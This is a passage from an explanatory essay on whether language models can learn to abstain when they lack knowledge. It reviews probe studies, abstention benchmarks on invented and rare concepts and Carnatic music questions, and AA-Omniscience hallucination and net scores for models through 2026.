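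Brzezinka also tried to separate right answers about the famous athletes from wrong ones. One probe reached 93% on the largest model, but results varied so much between models and grading rules that he calls this suggestive. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed scored up to 87% on this task, but was worse than using activations at separating famous names from invented ones. A developer might therefore use activations to check whether a model recognises a name, and repeated sampling to check whether it has the particular fact.

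Ferrando and colleagues found a similar difference when they searched a Gemma chat model for a feature that separates right from wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. The best feature had a ranking score of 73%. In ordinary web text, it is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Pretraining text therefore teaches models the idea of missing information, even if it seldom shows people admitting that they don't know an obscure fact.

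A model's activations can reveal missing knowledge that the spread of its predictions doesn't. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a real mountain, Mount Cook, with an invented one, Mount Silverhorn. The model predicted a specific height for each, and the entropy of its predictions was nearly the same (2.14 and 2.36). However, real names activated facts about what they named, while invented names activated only pieces of the name.

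This difference mostly disappears when a wrong answer comes from something the model has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes wrong answers with no basis in the model's knowledge from those based on a misleading association, such as naming a film's producer as its director. Activations for the second kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, because the model is retrieving learned information in both cases. Standard detectors therefore fail to identify these errors.

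A model can also mistake an unfamiliar name for a familiar one. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names. This evidence comes from the models' answers, not their activations, but it shows that recent models still make this error.

Partly covered subjects are the hardest case for a model whose refusals depend on recognition. Suppose a model answers every question about a person it recognises and declines every question about anyone else. Here is how it would do on ten questions about each of three people:

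| Person | Facts the model has | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Partly familiar | 3 of 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Well known | 9 of 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A model that declines to answer ten questions about a person will, after learning three facts about them, answer three questions correctly and make up answers to the other seven. More training text eventually fixes this, but the model may keep making up answers about a subject that appears on only a few pages.

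A question about the taliwi gong could fall into either of the first two rows. The model might refuse by default because "taliwi" is unfamiliar, or the familiar words "funeral" and "gong" might switch that refusal off. The recognition studies used names of people, places, films and songs, so they don't show which is more likely for a custom described mostly in ordinary words.

These findings suggest that a model can learn to be unsure about things it doesn't recognise. That rule falls between the two in dispute, since it is broader than "be unsure about obscure chess players" but narrower than "be unsure when you lack the fact". If every refusal in the training data concerns an unfamiliar name, all three rules fit the examples. To teach a model to be unsure whenever it lacks a fact, a developer would need examples in which it knows some facts about a person but not others, as in the training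 on the invented Avery Linwood.

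## How released models behave on rare, invented and underrepresented subjects

A user who asks about something unfamiliar sees only the model's answer, not any signals in its activations. Researchers can also test released models from their answers alone. They can see how a model responds to rare, invented and underrepresented subjects, but they usually can't tell which part of its training produced that behaviour, because developers publish few details about training.

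### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 concepts for *PHANTOMBENCH* and asked language models about them. To invent a technical term, they took a real one and replaced half of its words, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", using a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent a festival, election or battle, they joined a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for", to a distinctive part of another name, such as "Wagner". They discarded every concept that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of training text.

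A few of the remaining concepts may still exist, since someone could have held a Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival that Dolma doesn't mention. Most of the models also learned from other text, which may contain names that Dolma lacks. The exception is OLMo-7B, whose developers pretrained it on Dolma.

The researchers asked whether each concept exists, what it means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. Another model judged whether each answer was an abstention, which included replying that there is no such thing. These are the abstention rates of the six models that took the full test:

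| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95% | 86% | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 75% | 87% | 79% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 49% | 76% | 61% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54% | 13% | 23% | 16% | 27% |

Gemma 2 abstained on most of these questions, while Gemma 3, a newer and slightly larger model from the same developer, answered nearly three-quarters of them. Ferrando and colleagues found an internal signal for unknown names in the Gemma 2 family, and pretraining on more text seems unlikely to have left Gemma 3 without one. A change in post-training is a more plausible cause of the difference, although comparing finished models can't confirm it.

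Several models abstained much more often when asked whether a concept existed than when asked a question that assumed it did. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its lowest reasoning level. It abstained on 96% of questions about whether an invented term was real, but on only 27% of questions about where the concept came from. It could apparently detect that many of these terms were unfamiliar, yet it answered anyway when the question assumed they existed. The wording may explain some of this, because "Is this a real term?" hints that it might not be.

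GPT-OSS abstained more often at the medium reasoning level, but the improvement may reflect which questions it finished. Jung and Gonen counted only completed answers, and at this level the model often ran out of space while still reasoning. It completed 25% of its answers about where invented terms came from.

Larger models weren't reliably better at abstaining. Among the Qwen 3 models, abstention on questions about invented names of events, places and creative works rose from 73% at 1.7 billion parameters to 90% at 14 billion, then fell back to 73% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it fell from 95% at 8 billion to 79% at 70 billion. The newest commercial models in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from 2025, abstained on about two-thirds of these questions.

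Extra training on a subject didn't reliably help either. A medical version of Gemma 3 abstained on 53% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 10% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral abstained on 24%, compared with 33% for the general model, and a legal version of Mistral abstained on 10% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 36%. If training on a lot of text about a subject taught a model the limits of its knowledge, all three should have improved. This result fits the pessimistic argument's first two steps, since medical and legal texts mostly contain things their authors know. The specialised training may also have weakened the models' earlier tendency to abstain.

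An abstention can still contain a hallucination. Of the 64 abstentions the researchers read, 11 included a false statement about something related. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name. It then made up a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport briefly grounded a Delta plane.

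### Whether rare things get the same treatment

Users mostly ask about things that exist. Jung and Gonen tested whether models treat real concepts like invented ones, using rare concepts that appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus and common ones that appear at least 500 times. They asked eight models four kinds of question about terms and names, and calculated the abstention rate for each of the 64 combinations.

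Abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones. A model that often abstained on one kind of question about invented names usually did so for rare names too. The models also phrased their abstentions similarly in both cases. With common concepts, they more often assumed the concept existed and declined only to give its date or place, perhaps because a concept such as a disease has no obvious location.

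Abstention rates on invented and rare names can be highly correlated but far apart. If three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented names and on 50%, 30% and 10% of questions about rare ones, the correlation is 1, yet the third model answers 90% of questions about rare names. Jung and Gonen recorded only whether a model answered a question about a rare concept, not whether the answer was right. Some abstentions on rare concepts could therefore be over-abstentions, in which the model declined to give a fact it had learned.

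Human raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, with average specificity scores of 2.6 out of 5 for the invented names and 3.6 for the real ones. A model might therefore sometimes abstain because a name sounds vague, which wouldn't help it with a real, specific name it had never seen.

#### Invented things as training examples

These results make invented things more attractive as training examples, because generating them requires only a list of real terms from the subject. A developer with a medical glossary could invent thousands of medical concepts that a model can't know, without finding out which real medical facts it lacks. This answers much of the last step of the pessimistic argument, that nobody can write the examples without knowing what the model doesn't know. Even for Murut customs, a short list of ceremonies and instruments might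 be enough to start with.

But this correlation among existing models doesn't show that training a model to abstain on invented concepts would change how it treats rare ones, which Jung and Gonen didn't test. The wording of the training answers would also matter. "There is no such thing" is correct for the Battle for Wagner but false for the taliwi gong, while "I don't know of it" is true in both cases. A model that learned to give the first answer might deny the existence of every custom it hadn't read about.

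A developer would also have to include rare concepts that the model can already answer questions about, with correct answers. Otherwise, the model could fit all the examples by abstaining whenever a name looked odd. Even a careful mixture would mainly teach the model how to handle names it doesn't recognise, so it would still need other examples for cases like Karpathy's papers, where it recognises the name but lacks the fact.

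### Questions about South Indian music

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, also tested models on Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that they expected the training text to cover thinly. They wrote 900 multiple-choice questions about its ragas, which are roughly comparable to Western scales. In one, the model must pick which of four ragas derives from the parent raga Hanumatodi (the answer is Dhanyasi). The questions are in English, so the test changes only the subject, whereas in MSQA both the subjects and most of the languages are less well covered.

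Each question had a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so the fifth option was correct. They did the same with 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from PopQA, then tested six models with several prompts.

The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of these models, with two of the prompts. The plain prompt just presented the options. The strict one warned of the harm a wrong answer could do and told the model to reason step by step. The wrong and declined shares for answerable questions follow from the published rates:

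| Questions | Prompt | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | Plain | 48% | 44% | 8% | 33% |
| Carnatic music | Strict | 33% | 14% | 53% | 85% |
| MMLU | Plain | 77% | 21% | 2% | 26% |
| MMLU | Strict | 79% | 13% | 8% | 59% |
| PopQA | Plain | 91% | 1% | 8% | 84% |
| PopQA | Strict | 82% | 1% | 17% | 100% |

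With the strict prompt, GPT-4 Turbo declined more than half of the answerable questions about Carnatic music, but it declined selectively. The prompt removed 69% of the wrong answers to these questions and 32% of the right ones, almost the same proportions as Kim and colleagues achieved on biomedical questions by training a model to abstain. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have had some signal of which raga questions it could answer correctly, and a prompt was enough to make it use that signal. Some of the change may come from the step-by-step reasoning, which can alter a model's answers as well as whether it gives one.

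Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain worse on underrepresented subjects. Their results on Carnatic questions support this when compared with PopQA, where GPT-4 Turbo rarely went wrong even though some questions concern obscure things, but not when compared with MMLU. With the plain prompt, the model declined slightly fewer of the unanswerable MMLU questions than of the unanswerable Carnatic ones, although MMLU's exam subjects are well covered. Many MMLU questions require reasoning, so difficulty may matter as much as coverage.

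The other models varied widely. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the fifth option on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable Carnatic questions, and a warning about wrong answers raised this only to 10%. With the same warning but without the step-by-step reasoning, the open model Mixtral 8x22B went from 27% to 65%, while GPT-4 Turbo chose the fifth option on 51%. But Mixtral also declined about 41% of the answerable questions under that prompt, compared with only about 17% for GPT-4 Turbo.

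A model can choose the fifth option either because it has correctly ruled out the other four or because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the test can't distinguish between these reasons. The researchers also didn't count how often training text mentions Carnatic music. They took their ragas from Wikipedia and a book on the tradition, so the subject is better documented than many local customs.

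All six models are now old. The newer models in the 2026 MSQA test were still badly overconfident about local knowledge, even when warned. This result is less encouraging than GPT-4 Turbo's, but MSQA requires confidence scores and open answers, mostly in other languages, so the two tests don't show which of these differences matters.

Language can also affect chatbots that search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because it returns nothing about them. They suggest that in languages other than English, search might also return too little about real ones, so the chatbots would decline questions they should answer.

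### A score that counts wrong answers

Most of these tests cover older or smaller models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader and more current test by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 difficult questions have short, exact answers and cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models have to answer without searching the web, and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

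A grading model sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The test then reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. A rate of 80% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of the remaining questions, and abstained or was partly right on the rest, so the share of wrong answers across all questions can be lower.

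At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting were both 39% accurate, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. For every 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 390 | 390 | 220 | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 390 | 494 | 116 | 81% | −10 |

The two models got equally many questions right, but GPT-5 gave 104 more wrong answers. An ordinary accuracy ranking would show a tie. (Grok 4's published net score was just above zero, and the small difference here comes from rounding.)

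Comparing hallucination rates is fairest between models with equal accuracy, because a model's rate can rise when it learns more facts, even if it makes no more errors. Suppose Grok 4 learned 100 of the facts it had declined to give and still made 390 errors. Its hallucination rate would rise from 64% to 76%, because the same errors would make up a larger share of the 510 questions it still did not answer correctly.

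A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in the first results, at 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It answered about 22% incorrectly, more than it got right. A model that declined every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth out of 36.

### From November 2025 to November 2026

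Only three of those 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. Its accuracy of 36% was slightly below that of Grok 4 and GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was 48%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to greater knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro was 53% accurate, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was no more likely than the older model to abstain when it lacked the correct answer.

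A year after the launch, the results were very different. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Gemini 4 Argon, released about two weeks before Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

High scores can come from knowledge or from restraint. If $A$ is a model's accuracy and $H$ its hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

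$$\text{net score} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1-A)\bigr],$$

so any two of the published figures give the third. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Carbon's figures imply that it was about 59% accurate and gave wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions. It had fewer right answers than Fable, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

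Argon's case is more extreme. It wasn't among the top three, so its net score was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means its accuracy was at most about 48%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions. The test doesn't show how many of these it could have answered correctly if pressed, so it may have declined some unnecessarily.

Press coverage has mixed up the two measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon had the highest net score.

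Scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, because versions 1 and 1.1 use different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1, half as many as before. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models hadn't changed. For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines the other 300. Its net score is 30 and its hallucination rate is 40%. If the tester removes 300 of the questions the model got right, its net score falls to zero, but its hallucination rate stays at 40%.

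Removing easy questions therefore can't explain the rise in the best net score from 13 to 54, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The fall in the lowest hallucination rate, from 26% to 4%, is also too large to dismiss, though the change of questions may have affected it.

Developers now have more reason to train models to admit ignorance. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues found that the influential evaluations they surveyed gave almost no credit for doing so. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, weighted at 5%, alongside accuracy at 10%.

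### What is known about the training

Two accounts of Google's 2026 models describe improvements in honesty but are too general to show how Google taught the models to abstain. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model card and safety report, that hallucinations are down, but says of training only that it used the usual variety of data sources and typical methods. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports Google's claim that Carbon is more transparent and honest, based partly on a test for "unsupported claims".

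Argon's low rate is good evidence that a large commercial model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong while still answering many others. It doesn't show which examples or rewards produced this behaviour. Google could have fine-tuned the model on questions it got wrong, penalised wrong answers in reinforcement learning, trained it on questions about invented things, or combined these methods.

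Google could also have written examples of abstention for every field in the test, since Artificial Analysis publishes the list of topics. Argon's abstentions would then fit the pessimistic argument, because the model would have had examples on every subject where it abstained. If Google instead trained it to abstain on a few subjects and it then did so on the rest, the same score would support the view that it had learned a general rule. Good scores overall are less likely to come from memorising the sample of questions that Artificial Analysis has released. Across 86 models, net scores on those questions were on average within 0.2 points of net scores on the private ones.

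Every model tested on AA-Omniscience receives an explicit instruction to admit ignorance, which most users don't give. In the video test by Pramono and colleagues, a similar instruction made Gemini 3.1 Pro abstain far more often on unanswerable questions. A model that readily declines to answer on AA-Omniscience might therefore guess more often in an ordinary conversation.

AA-Omniscience doesn't cover the least documented subjects either. Jackson and colleagues chose its fields partly for their economic importance, and together they account for 44% of American wages. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. One question asks which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case. Few people know the answer, but it comes from a published court decision, and web text covers American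 law at length. A model can learn from thousands of similar cases which details it is likely to remember. It has had far less opportunity to learn this about Murut funerals, so even Argon's 4% gives little indication of how often Argon would invent the number of gong strokes.
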